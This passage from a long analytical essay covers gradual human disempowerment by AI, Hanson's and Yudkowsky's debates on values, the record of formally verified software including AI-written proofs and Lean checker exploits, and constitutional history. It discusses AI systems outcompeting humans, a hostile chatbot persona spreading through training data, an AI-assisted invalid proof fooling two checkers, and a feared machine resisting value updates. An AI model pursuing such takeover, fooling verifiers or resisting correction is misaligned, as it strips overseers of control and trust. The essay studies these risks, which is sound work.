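Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. People can reliably buy coffee because they earn money by working, and because farmers and baristas want to earn money too. If machines do the work, people lose their wages and businesses start to serve whoever still has money. Firms that insist on human supervision lose to those that don't. The change can also start before the machines are ready, because few people will train for a job they expect to disappear.

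In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are richer than today, but almost all economic activity serves purposes that mean nothing to them. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford food.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that the first competition will be between people who work alone and teams of people and AI. If the teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, an increasing amount of important work will be out of line with those values.

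Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an ideology could do terrible harm but tended to disappear if it ruined the communities that believed in it. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could remove this limit, because an idea could then keep spreading among machines no matter how much it harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave similarly. The harm was small, and Sydney spread in large part because people were fascinated by it, so it is only weak evidence that a culture could exist mainly among machines.

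Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Their need for educated workers and willing soldiers has encouraged them to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and had automated police would need its citizens much less. It could still hold elections, but AI systems might draft the laws, advise the politicians who voted on them and predict protests early enough for the government to prevent them.

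Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026) makes the same comparison. It argues for taxing AI by the token (the unit of text that language models process) and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their reason to. It wrongly claims that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Gulf governments have shared a good deal of their oil income with citizens while giving them little say in government, so the comparison is better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment.

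Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy state to correct a failing economy shifts the burden to the state. If the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI, people can buy food again, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs them. Redistribution has the same weakness in the one per cent example, because the transfers continue only while the collector wants to make them.

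Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They expect the restrictions to be mostly stopgaps. The more wealth a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

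### Resistance and the pace of change

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, and that they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the slide. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when depositors who fear a bank will fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could set off mass movements and conflict before the AI arrives, a break he calls a social singularity.

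Jedlička's criticism gives reason to think a smooth, unnoticed decline is less likely. It is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and organise, and who discuss checks between the economy, culture and the state at length but expect them to fail. Resistance also works better early, while strikers can still stop production and soldiers can still refuse orders. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect people to resist, but he doesn't show that they would succeed.

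Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. Two of them had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and that resilience is the most neglected defence.

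If they are right, governments have time to set up taxes and norms while people still have the power to insist on them. But a slower pace only lengthens the periods in the table. The same agents still grow faster, and a company that reorganises around AI sooner than its rivals may benefit.

Slow progress in AI could also have sudden effects. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms, finds two patterns. Roughly, if firms do best with a mix of people and machines, they reduce the human share of their workforce gradually. If they do best with only people or only machines, human firms can last a long time and then disappear all at once when machine firms become cheaper. In the second case, steady employment figures would not be good evidence that human jobs are safe.

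Researchers haven't agreed on a measure of human influence, so it's hard to say how much people have already lost. Even for military systems alone, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a first step by scoring effective human influence from 0 to 1. Permanent disempowerment requires both a low score and no realistic way for people to regain influence, and dependence on machines doesn't always lead to it.

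Most people already depend on electricity grids that they couldn't rebuild, but they still have a say in how governments run them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how dependence on AI could become permanent. Each gain in speed requires more AI to keep up, people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and eventually nobody can remove the machines without risking collapse. The disagreement over gradual disempowerment therefore depends on whether people could interrupt this process before the last stage.

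### Whether ownership could outlast usefulness

Hanson's retirees live well on what they own although nobody needs their work, and perhaps everyone could do the same. The danger is that people's share of all wealth may shrink. Suppose people own 90% of it, and machine-run firms that belong to nobody own the other 10%. Both earn 5% a year, but people spend 2% of their wealth each year while the firms reinvest everything. People's share falls to 50% in about 109 years, though by then they are more than 20 times richer.

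In this example, people lose ground only because the firms have no human owners, so they would not lose ground if people owned every firm. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents should act through corporations with human owners, and answers the objection that this would hasten gradual disempowerment. It argues that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that a human owner would not naturally want a company's assets to serve an AI's private goals.

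That advantage conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's idea that AIs should own property so that they have something to lose by fighting. Giving AIs property could make war less likely, but it could also create the owners who gradually overtake people. A government could keep the human and machine shares of wealth steady by taxing machine wealth at a slightly higher rate, if it still answered to people.

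Owners also need to keep up with new sources of wealth. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Hanson promised survival at most. In *Two Visions of Heritage* he doubted that anyone would enforce a system that gave most future income to a few "ancients", and expected only limited rights to last. Yudkowsky asked him how a poor majority of AIs would replace such a system, and what they would be thinking as they did it. A majority able to replace that system could presumably abolish the limited rights too.

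### Too little competition between cultures

Hanson has since come to worry that some kinds of competition are too weak. In essays from 2023 and 2024, he argues that the feedback that once favoured cultures good for their members has faded, causing a "cultural drift" that he thinks could be catastrophic, though not necessarily fatal to humanity. For most of history, the world had thousands of separate cultures, and those with sufficiently harmful habits died out or copied their neighbours. Now it has far fewer, most of them rich, peaceful and changing quickly, so a harmful habit can spread almost everywhere before competition acts against it. His main example is falling birth rates.

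Hanson warns on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find a way to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. This complicates his 2008 view that competition steadily accumulates useful content. That accumulation apparently depends on having many separate cultures, and modern life has been merging them.

Alexander fears that competition destroys values, while Hanson now fears that values decay without it. Both could be right, because companies can compete fiercely inside a world culture that has no rivals. Miller's framework of many small players would not solve Hanson's problem if they all shared one culture, because a single bad habit would then make them all fail at once.

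Hanson's test of a culture, whether it spreads, also differs from most people's. A society in which women had no choice but to raise eight children might spread very successfully, but few people who want to preserve human values would be pleased if it prevailed.

### The danger of fixing values too early

Human values have always changed, so there is a risk in making them permanent while they are still in the majority, even if competition threatens them. Kulveit and colleagues note that many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western emphasis on individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. The transfer that keeps a value at 99% works equally well for any value, including the tolerance of slavery.

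This objection applies less to Yudkowsky's position than it seems to, because the values he wants to make permanent would come from human reflection. He personally pictures a good superintelligence setting up better rules for the world, fading into the background and finally disappearing when nobody needs it. By default, though, he expected an AI to accidentally corrupt its own values and then protect the corrupted values, making the drift permanent.

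Waiting is also risky. Suppose there is a 50% chance that today's values contain a terrible mistake. Each century of debate halves the chance that the mistake remains, but also brings a 10% chance that competition destroys human values. Locking in values now gives a 50% chance of a good result. Waiting one century raises that to 67.5%, and waiting two raises it to about 71%. Waiting three lowers it to about 68%, because the added risk of destruction outweighs the benefit of further debate.

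A lower risk makes a longer debate worthwhile, so taxes and norms that slow the erosion are useful even if they can't stop it. But if the risk were 40% a century, waiting even one century would cut the chance of a good result from 50% to 45%, and people would do better to lock in their values immediately, along with any mistakes in them.

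## The track record of formally verified systems

Formal guarantees are easier to judge than forecasts of how competition will affect values over several centuries, which nobody can check yet. Engineers finished the first large verified programs about twenty years ago, and other people have been trying to break them ever since.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls everything else on the machine, so a mistake in it can expose every program. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the C code of their kernel, seL4, does what its specification requires. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, uses seL4 to show how much work verification used to be. The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of C, or about half a day's work and 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

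Designing and writing the kernel had taken only about two person-years. Klein's team expected a second kernel to take less work to verify than the first, around six person-years, because much of the effort had gone into reusable tools.

Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof found another 144. The finished theorem rules out, among other things, crashes and reading past the end of a block of memory. It originally assumed that the hardware, the compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the machine were correct. For one type of processor, a later proof removed the need to trust the compiler by checking the compiled program directly.

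DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid professional hackers to attack seL4 and other verified software in a programme called HACMS, which ran from 2012 to 2017. When it began, this "red team" could easily take over the programme's aircraft. Engineers then rebuilt the software of Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter, using seL4 to isolate the parts of one of its computers from each other. In 2015 the red team had six weeks to attack the helicopter, starting with control of one of those parts. They couldn't break out of it or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

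This is impressive, but the trial tested the whole redesign. The engineers had also divided the software into compartments and secured its communications, and nobody repeated the trial with the same compartments and an unverified kernel. A hostile state might also spend much longer than six weeks on a real target.

### Random programs against CompCert

There is a better comparison for compilers, which turn source code into the machine code that a processor runs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a compiler for C that dates from 2005, among the first major successes of large-scale verification. Roughly, its theorem is that if CompCert turns a source program $S$ with well-defined behaviour into machine code $C$, then

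$$\text{behaviours}(C) \subseteq \text{behaviours}(S)$$

The machine code can't do anything that the source program didn't allow.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested CompCert and about ten other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs that each had only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, many of them in GCC and LLVM, which much of the world's software depends on.

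CompCert had bugs too. Some were wrong-code bugs, which make a compiler silently produce a program that does the wrong thing. These were in the front end, which reads the source code and which the proof didn't then cover. Another bug came from CompCert's mathematical description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction. CompCert could therefore produce a number that didn't fit. The assembler, which processes the compiler's output, rejected the instruction, so the bug did no harm.

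"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports that about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert found no bugs in the part that optimises code, which is formally verified. Every other compiler tested had bugs in that part. CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than GCC, which leaves fewer opportunities for error, but I doubt that this accounts for the whole difference.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

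In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and must agree on it even when messages go missing and machines crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three such systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, simulated network and disk errors, and looked for bugs already found in similar unverified systems.

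They spent more than eight months looking and found 16 bugs, none of them in the implementation of the protocols, the rules the computers follow to reach agreement. Mature unverified systems have many known bugs in their protocol implementations.

Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, the code (typically a few hundred lines) that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. For example, Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost the data. A client could also slip extra commands into a single request by including a line break. Nine of these eleven bugs could make a server crash or hang.

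One of the crashes happened in code that came directly from the verified part. A function ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof guaranteed that the function would give the right answer, but didn't cover how much memory it would need.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet ignored duplicate copies of a request, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. If the request were a payment, the customer could then pay twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider duplicate handling part of the property they were proving. The second bug was a check in one of Chapar's example programs that could never fail, because it tested a condition the program had already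 confirmed.

The last three bugs were in the tools that ran the verification, and two of these could let an incorrect program pass.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, as the study acknowledges. Still, the bugs were concentrated in a small, identifiable area, and a testing kit the team built for that area could detect 13 of the 16.

A proof about a design leaves even more room for error than a proof about code. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification of its core. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* credits such specifications with preventing many mistakes, but it also describes bugs in programs written to follow Raft's. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has a commercial interest in making this point, but Fonseca and colleagues' results support it.

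### Attacks that left the proof intact

In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on the security standard that nearly all Wi-Fi networks used. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part, and both claims are still true.

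When the third message arrives, the phone sends the fourth and then installs the key. An attacker blocks the fourth message, so the router assumes that the phone missed the third and sends it again. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets the counter that makes the encryption of each packet different. It may then encrypt two packets, $p_1$ and $p_2$, with the same stream of bits $k$:

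$$c_1 = p_1 \oplus k, \quad c_2 = p_2 \oplus k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c_1 \oplus c_2 = p_1 \oplus p_2$$

Here $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Someone who can guess $p_1$, perhaps because it is the standard opening of a web request, can work out $p_2$ without learning the key. The proof was about keeping the key secret, but Wi-Fi users wanted their messages kept secret. Nobody had included a rule that a phone should install each key only once.

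Cryptographic proofs also depend on a model of what an attacker can do. People use SSH to log in to distant computers, and a 2002 paper proved that close variants of its encryption were secure. In that paper's model, the receiver takes in a whole message before accepting or rejecting it, so the model could not represent a server that waits for more data. Real SSH software has to decrypt the first few bytes to find out how long the message is, then wait for the rest. In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson sent a captured piece of encrypted text as the start of a new message, then added data a little at a time until the server reported an error. The amount the server had waited for revealed part of the hidden text. Each attempt had only about a one in 16,000 chance of recovering 14 bits, and it broke the connection, so the practical danger was modest.

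Hardware can undermine any of these proofs. The proofs assume that memory keeps what a program stores in it, but the Rowhammer attack corrupts memory cells by repeatedly reading their neighbours. Yoongu Kim and colleagues caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested in 2014.

Spectre, an attack made public in January 2018, is subtler. Suppose a program checks that a position is inside a list before reading the item there, and a proof confirms that the check always happens. To save time, a modern processor guesses the result of the check and reads ahead. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards what it read, but the read leaves a trace in its fast memory. If the item was secret, another program can recover it by timing its own reads. The secret escapes even though the first program's output is exactly what the proof guarantees. The developers of seL4 had to add a defence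 against Meltdown, a related attack published at the same time.

Processors had been guessing in this way for about two decades. The guarantee for the DNA synthesis machine depended on $\epsilon$, the chance at each step that the world model is wrong. It's hard to see how anyone in 2010 could have sensibly estimated the chance of something like Spectre.

### What AI has done to the cost

When verification took half a day of work per line of code, it made sense for a kernel and very little else. In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make it mainstream. Keles (November 2026) wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that it was hard to deny this had happened.

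The largest project so far is described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and a company called Theorem had the AI model Claude prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs in the hope of making it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these test programs. Roughly,

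$$\forall x\; \big(|x| < 64\ \text{MB} \;\rightarrow\; \text{the program exits normally on input } x\big)$$

where exiting normally means no crash, no memory error and no failed check. A fuzz test might try billions of inputs. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ inputs under 64 MB, and the proof covers all of them.

During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading a common file format. The proofs come to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is 33 lines of proof per instruction, compared with 23 per line of C for seL4, so the proofs haven't become shorter, but people no longer have to write them.

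These results have important limits. The test programs do one thing at a time. The proofs cover versions compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers use, running in a model of the Linux operating system. The property is also weak. Unless a test happens to check the answer, a library that refused to open any file would pass, much as an empty list passed the first specification for sorting.

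Other projects have addressed some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a Linux program's entire execution on x86, the usual type of processor in servers. Proofs about compiled code also remove the need to trust a compiler, so a wrong-code bug like those in CompCert's front end couldn't go undetected.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind proved much richer properties. Their AI agents worked on the code behind the messaging app Signal and showed, for instance, that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read yesterday's messages. This connects a proof about a protocol to the machine code that carries it out, which the Wi-Fi proof did not do. The proof applies to a small program for one-to-one conversations that the team built around Signal's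 library, not to everything in the library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

The Signal proof is 6.5 million lines long and rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. No proof checker can confirm that those 26,000 lines mean what people want, and checking them by hand at one line a minute would take about eleven working weeks. Mathematical statements are often easier to check. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write a 13-million-line proof, but the theorem fits on one line: there are no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Anyone can see whether that is the right statement.

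Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that verifying the mathematics of one of the company's systems took only one to two times as long as writing the paper about it. The work uncovered a real bug, as well as mistakes in the definitions that people had to trust. The team noticed most of these mistakes only after building a tool that made the definitions easier to read.

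Keles worries that the old way of catching such mistakes no longer works. When seL4 and CompCert were new, experts studied their specifications for years and built other systems on them. AI may have multiplied the amount of supposedly verified software a thousandfold, without a matching increase in the number of experts. He would like people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

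### Attacks on the proof checker

Kleppmann had also written that it would be virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, because checkers are small and themselves verified. In July 2026, however, an invalid proof got past the kernel, the trusted checker of Lean, a programming language for proofs. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes how Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it only because the kernel had failed to check part of a definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of his report.

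The disproof had also passed a second checker, nanoda, which someone else had written in another programming language. Nanoda had a different bug, which its developer had fixed a week earlier, so this wasn't a common-cause failure. But the calculation for two independent auditors fails when the fraudster can study both and look for a fraud that neither will catch. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

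Software around the kernel can fail as well. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof, a few lines long, with Lean's check marks beside it. The trick exploited a bug in a function that extracts pieces of text, so the kernel was not at fault this time. The team found the bug while testing an AI model on code review.

By October, Lean's developers had responded with more proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it will never accept a contradiction. Claude wrote the proof under close human supervision. The proof assumes that a form of set theory is consistent, so it relies on a stronger system to justify trust in a weaker one, which Löb's theorem allows. A bug in the compiler that builds the kernel could still make it go wrong. A second version in another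 language guards against this, since the two compilers are unlikely to have the same bug.

AI-written proofs therefore need more care than human ones did. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three of those without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker catches. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that readers should run certain tests before relying on AI-written Lean code, and that in many cases, including OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet run them systematically.

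### Where the failures were

This table sorts the failures by whether the fault was in the proof, in the specification or in the assumptions.

| Failure | Place | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False disproof of the Collatz conjecture | Proof | An invalid argument passed two checkers |
| IronFleet's duplicate requests | Specification | It didn't require each request to take effect only once |
| Check in Chapar's example program | Specification | The check could never fail |
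| KRACK | Specification | It covered the secrecy of the key but not how often a phone installs it |
| Eleven shim-layer bugs in Verdi and Chapar | Assumptions | The network, disk or memory behaved differently |
| Three bugs in IronFleet's verification tools | Assumptions | The tools themselves were faulty |
| CompCert's front end and PowerPC description | Assumptions | Unverified code, and a missing limit on a number |
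| Attack on SSH | Assumptions | The model had no partly received messages |
| Rowhammer and Spectre | Assumptions | The hardware did things that the model left out |
| Fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Assumptions | Software outside the kernel was faulty |

A few of these cases could be classified differently. Every machine-checked proof assumes that its checker is sound, so the Collatz case partly belongs under assumptions too. Someone might also call KRACK a fault in the model of the phone.

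Part of the pattern is true by definition, because a system meets its specification if the proof is valid and its assumptions hold. Any remaining fault must then be in the specification. How often the assumptions hold in practice can only be learned from experience. In the tests of CompCert and the distributed systems, the verified parts rarely broke in the ways that the proofs ruled out, while comparable unverified parts did break in those ways. These results suggest that the assumptions hold often enough to make verified code more reliable. They are good evidence for using proofs on kernels, compilers and encryption, and probably on the control program of the DNA machine.

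This track record is much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's original hope. Every specification here describes something engineers already understood well, such as reading memory or translating a program, and people still left out duplicate requests and reinstalled keys. None of these specifications refers to what anyone values. When someone noticed a gap, they could add a clause and issue an update, whereas Yudkowsky worried about a machine that would resist the update.

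None of these systems faced an opponent more capable than the people who built it. HACMS used a team of human hackers. The closest case to a stronger opponent came in the summer of 2026, after the Collatz disproof, when a researcher at OpenAI used an AI trained for cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel, and it found several more mistakes. The second checker caught all of them, which is reassuring. But Lean's developers knew they were under attack, had help from the company whose AI was searching the kernel, and could replace the kernel within days.

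## The historical record of constitutions, courts and markets

Societies repair their institutions much more slowly than Lean's developers repaired their kernel, but people have been trying to break those institutions for centuries, so there are many more failures to learn from. Miller and his co-authors base much of their argument on this record. In their Foresight Institute chapter, they start with the US Constitution and then recommend studying others, including those of Switzerland, postwar Germany, the Dutch Republic, the Holy Roman Empire and the Peloponnesian League of ancient Greece.

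The last three are discouraging models because each spread power among its members for a long time but eventually faced an outsider it couldn't resist. A French invasion brought down the Dutch Republic in 1795, the Holy Roman Empire dissolved in 1806 under pressure from Napoleon, and the Peloponnesian League broke up after Thebes defeated Sparta in 371 BC.

### Veto points and slavery in the United States

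A bill becomes federal law in the US if the House of Representatives and the Senate both pass it and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber override the president's veto. Courts can still refuse to apply it if it conflicts with the Constitution. Each of these steps is a veto point, where one body can stop the others. An amendment to the Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both chambers and then three-quarters of the states, so 13 of the 50 states can block one. The 13 least populous states together have less than 5% of the population.

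Suppose a proposal has to get past $k$ bodies, and each lets it through with an independent probability $q$. The proposal succeeds with probability

$$q^k$$

If a change must pass four independent veto points, and each has a 0.5 probability of approving it, the change has about a 6% chance of passing. The same calculation applies to a tyrant's decree and to the repair of an old injustice, so veto points protect whatever is already in place.

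The U.S. Constitution, which took effect in 1789, required elections at fixed intervals. Americans have held them ever since, even in 1864, during the Civil War. The Constitution also protected slavery. It counted three-fifths of enslaved people when allotting House seats, which gave slave states extra votes. It required free states to return people who escaped, and it stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. The enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860.

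Fifteen states allowed slavery in 1860. If all of them had stayed in the Union and refused to give it up, they could still block an amendment abolishing it today, because the other 35 would fall short of the 38 required. The Supreme Court made matters worse in 1857, when it held in Dred Scott that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not keep slavery out of the western territories. Markets didn't help either, since buyers valued enslaved people at a total of roughly $3 billion in 1860, by most estimates more than the country's railways and factories put together.

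Slavery ended in the United States after a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. Federal troops later stopped protecting Black voters in the South. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904, though the amendment had not changed. Segregation also met some commercial resistance. The economist Jennifer Roback found that streetcar companies in several Southern cities opposed separate seating because it cost them money, but they complied when the law required it.

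The U.S. Constitution did not even protect the people it left enslaved from tyranny. It did much better at preserving a process that later generations could use, but many of the people who most needed that process had no part in it until the Union Army intervened.

### England after 1688

England offers a more promising case, because the Crown had broken its promises whenever it suited and still came under lasting control. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe how the early Stuart kings treated their creditors. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for a year at 10%. He paid the interest but refused to repay the principal, then paid nothing for several years, and the lenders had to wait until 1628. Judges served at the king's pleasure, and the Stuarts dismissed two chief justices for ruling against them. In the 1680s the Crown rewrote the charters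 of many towns to control whom they elected. Of the 104 members those towns sent to Parliament, only one belonged to the Whig opposition.

After James II turned on his own supporters as well, they joined the opposition and removed him in the Glorious Revolution of 1688. From then on only Parliament could raise new taxes, and it soon gained the right to audit government spending. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could approve it, so anyone seeking a favour at public expense needed the support of both.

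North and Weingast give two reasons why the Crown kept to this arrangement and why its promise to do so was credible. Parliament's side had dethroned two kings within forty years and could plausibly do it again. Parliament also gave the new king, William, enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France, so he had less reason to seize anyone's wealth.

Interest rates can test this argument, because lenders charge more when they expect a borrower to cheat. Let $s$ be the return on a safe loan and $d$ the chance that the borrower repays nothing. A lender who wants to break even on average charges a rate $r$ such that

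$$(1-d)(1+r) = 1+s$$

If $s$ is 5%, a 10% chance of default raises the rate to about 17%, and a 1% chance raises it to only about 6%. The government's borrowing costs should therefore have fallen sharply once people believed its promises.

Interest rates on British government debt did fall eventually, but Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that they stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also rose and fell with Dutch ones, and Britain didn't borrow more cheaply than European countries where property was less secure. Some lenders had accepted low rates even before the 1688 revolution. In 1680 the Corporation of London, which governed the City, briefly paid only about 4%, as little as borrowers in Amsterdam. But low rates can reflect misplaced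 trust, as they did when the Corporation stopped paying interest on its unsecured debt three years later.

Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets don't reward institutional reform in the short run. This is consistent with the mechanism North and Weingast describe, since lenders may take a generation to believe a government. But that could be far too long if machines are changing the economy every year.

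The new security also did not extend to everyone. The revolution increased the power of people with wealth, and few others could vote. In 1698 Parliament ended the Royal African Company's monopoly and opened the slave trade to any English merchant who paid a 10% duty. Limited government and freer markets made life much worse for the people those merchants shipped across the Atlantic. The balance between Crown and Parliament did not last either, because the Crown grew weaker in the late eighteenth century and could do less to restrain Parliament.

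### How long constitutions last

Defenders of institutions tend to choose examples that survived. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton corrected for this in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) by collecting national constitutions from 1789 onwards, including those that failed. They found that constitutions last about 19 years on average.

If every constitution ran the same risk each year, the chance that one would last $t$ years would be

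$$e^{-t/19}$$

The US Constitution has been in force for 237 years. By this formula the chance of that is about one in 260,000, and countries have adopted fewer than a thousand constitutions. The risk clearly varies between countries, so something about the United States or its constitution is unusual. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are detailed, when they are easier to amend, and when more groups take part in writing and enforcing them. The US Constitution is an exception because it is short and very hard to amend, so its age is not a good reason to copy it.

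A constitution that doesn't last hasn't necessarily failed. Sweden peacefully replaced its 1809 constitution in the 1970s and remained a democracy. Thomas Jefferson told Madison in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the living shouldn't have to obey the dead. His proposal might appeal to people who want to preserve the process by which values change, but those who want to fix their content would strongly object.

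Written rights have a mixed record as well. *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), by Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, compares constitutions with what governments do. Constitutional bans on torture and guarantees of free speech don't, on the whole, reduce torture or censorship. Rights to form a union, start a political party or practise a religion seem to work better. Chilton and Versteeg explain this by arguing that these rights create organisations with members, money and a reason to fight back, whereas a prisoner facing torture is usually alone. Cause and effect are difficult to separate here, since governments that already intend to respect unions may be more likely to promise to do so. Still, the explanation fits what happened in Louisiana, where the right was in writing but the organised force had left.

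### Weimar Germany

Germany adopted a democratic constitution in 1919, with a long list of rights and a powerful parliament, the Reichstag. Article 48 allowed the president to suspend some of those rights and issue decrees in an emergency. The Reichstag could cancel a decree, but the president could dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930 the Reichstag cancelled a decree that imposed a budget, and President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued the budget again. In 1932 the president issued 66 emergency decrees, while the Reichstag passed only five ordinary laws.

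Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor in January 1933, as the constitution allowed him to. A month later, after a fire at the Reichstag building, a decree suspended free speech and protection from arbitrary arrest. On 23 March the Reichstag voted on the Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet make laws by itself, including ones that departed from the constitution. The act needed two-thirds of the votes and got 444 out of 538.

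Stormtroopers surrounded the building while the Reichstag voted on the Enabling Act in 1933. Arrests and threats had kept away all 81 Communist members and 26 Social Democrats. If every member had been free to vote, and the Catholic Centre Party's 73 members had voted no, the act would have received less than 60%, short of the two-thirds it needed. The Centre Party voted yes in exchange for assurances that Hitler didn't honour. On paper, the act met the rule for changing the constitution, which Hitler's government never needed to repeal.

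The same constitution had survived a cruder attack in March 1920, when rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and the government fled. Workers went on a general strike, civil servants refused to carry out the rebels' orders, and the coup collapsed in four days. In early 1933 about six million Germans were out of work, and union leaders doubted that a strike could succeed when employers could easily replace the strikers. Mutual hatred also kept Communists and Social Democrats from acting together. Still, the difference between the two years supports the central worry about gradual disempowerment, that people lose their influence over a state when it no longer needs their work.

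West Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that gives up the protection of human dignity or abolishes the federal system, however large the majority. No majority that also controls the police has yet tested this clause.

### Democratic decline since 2005

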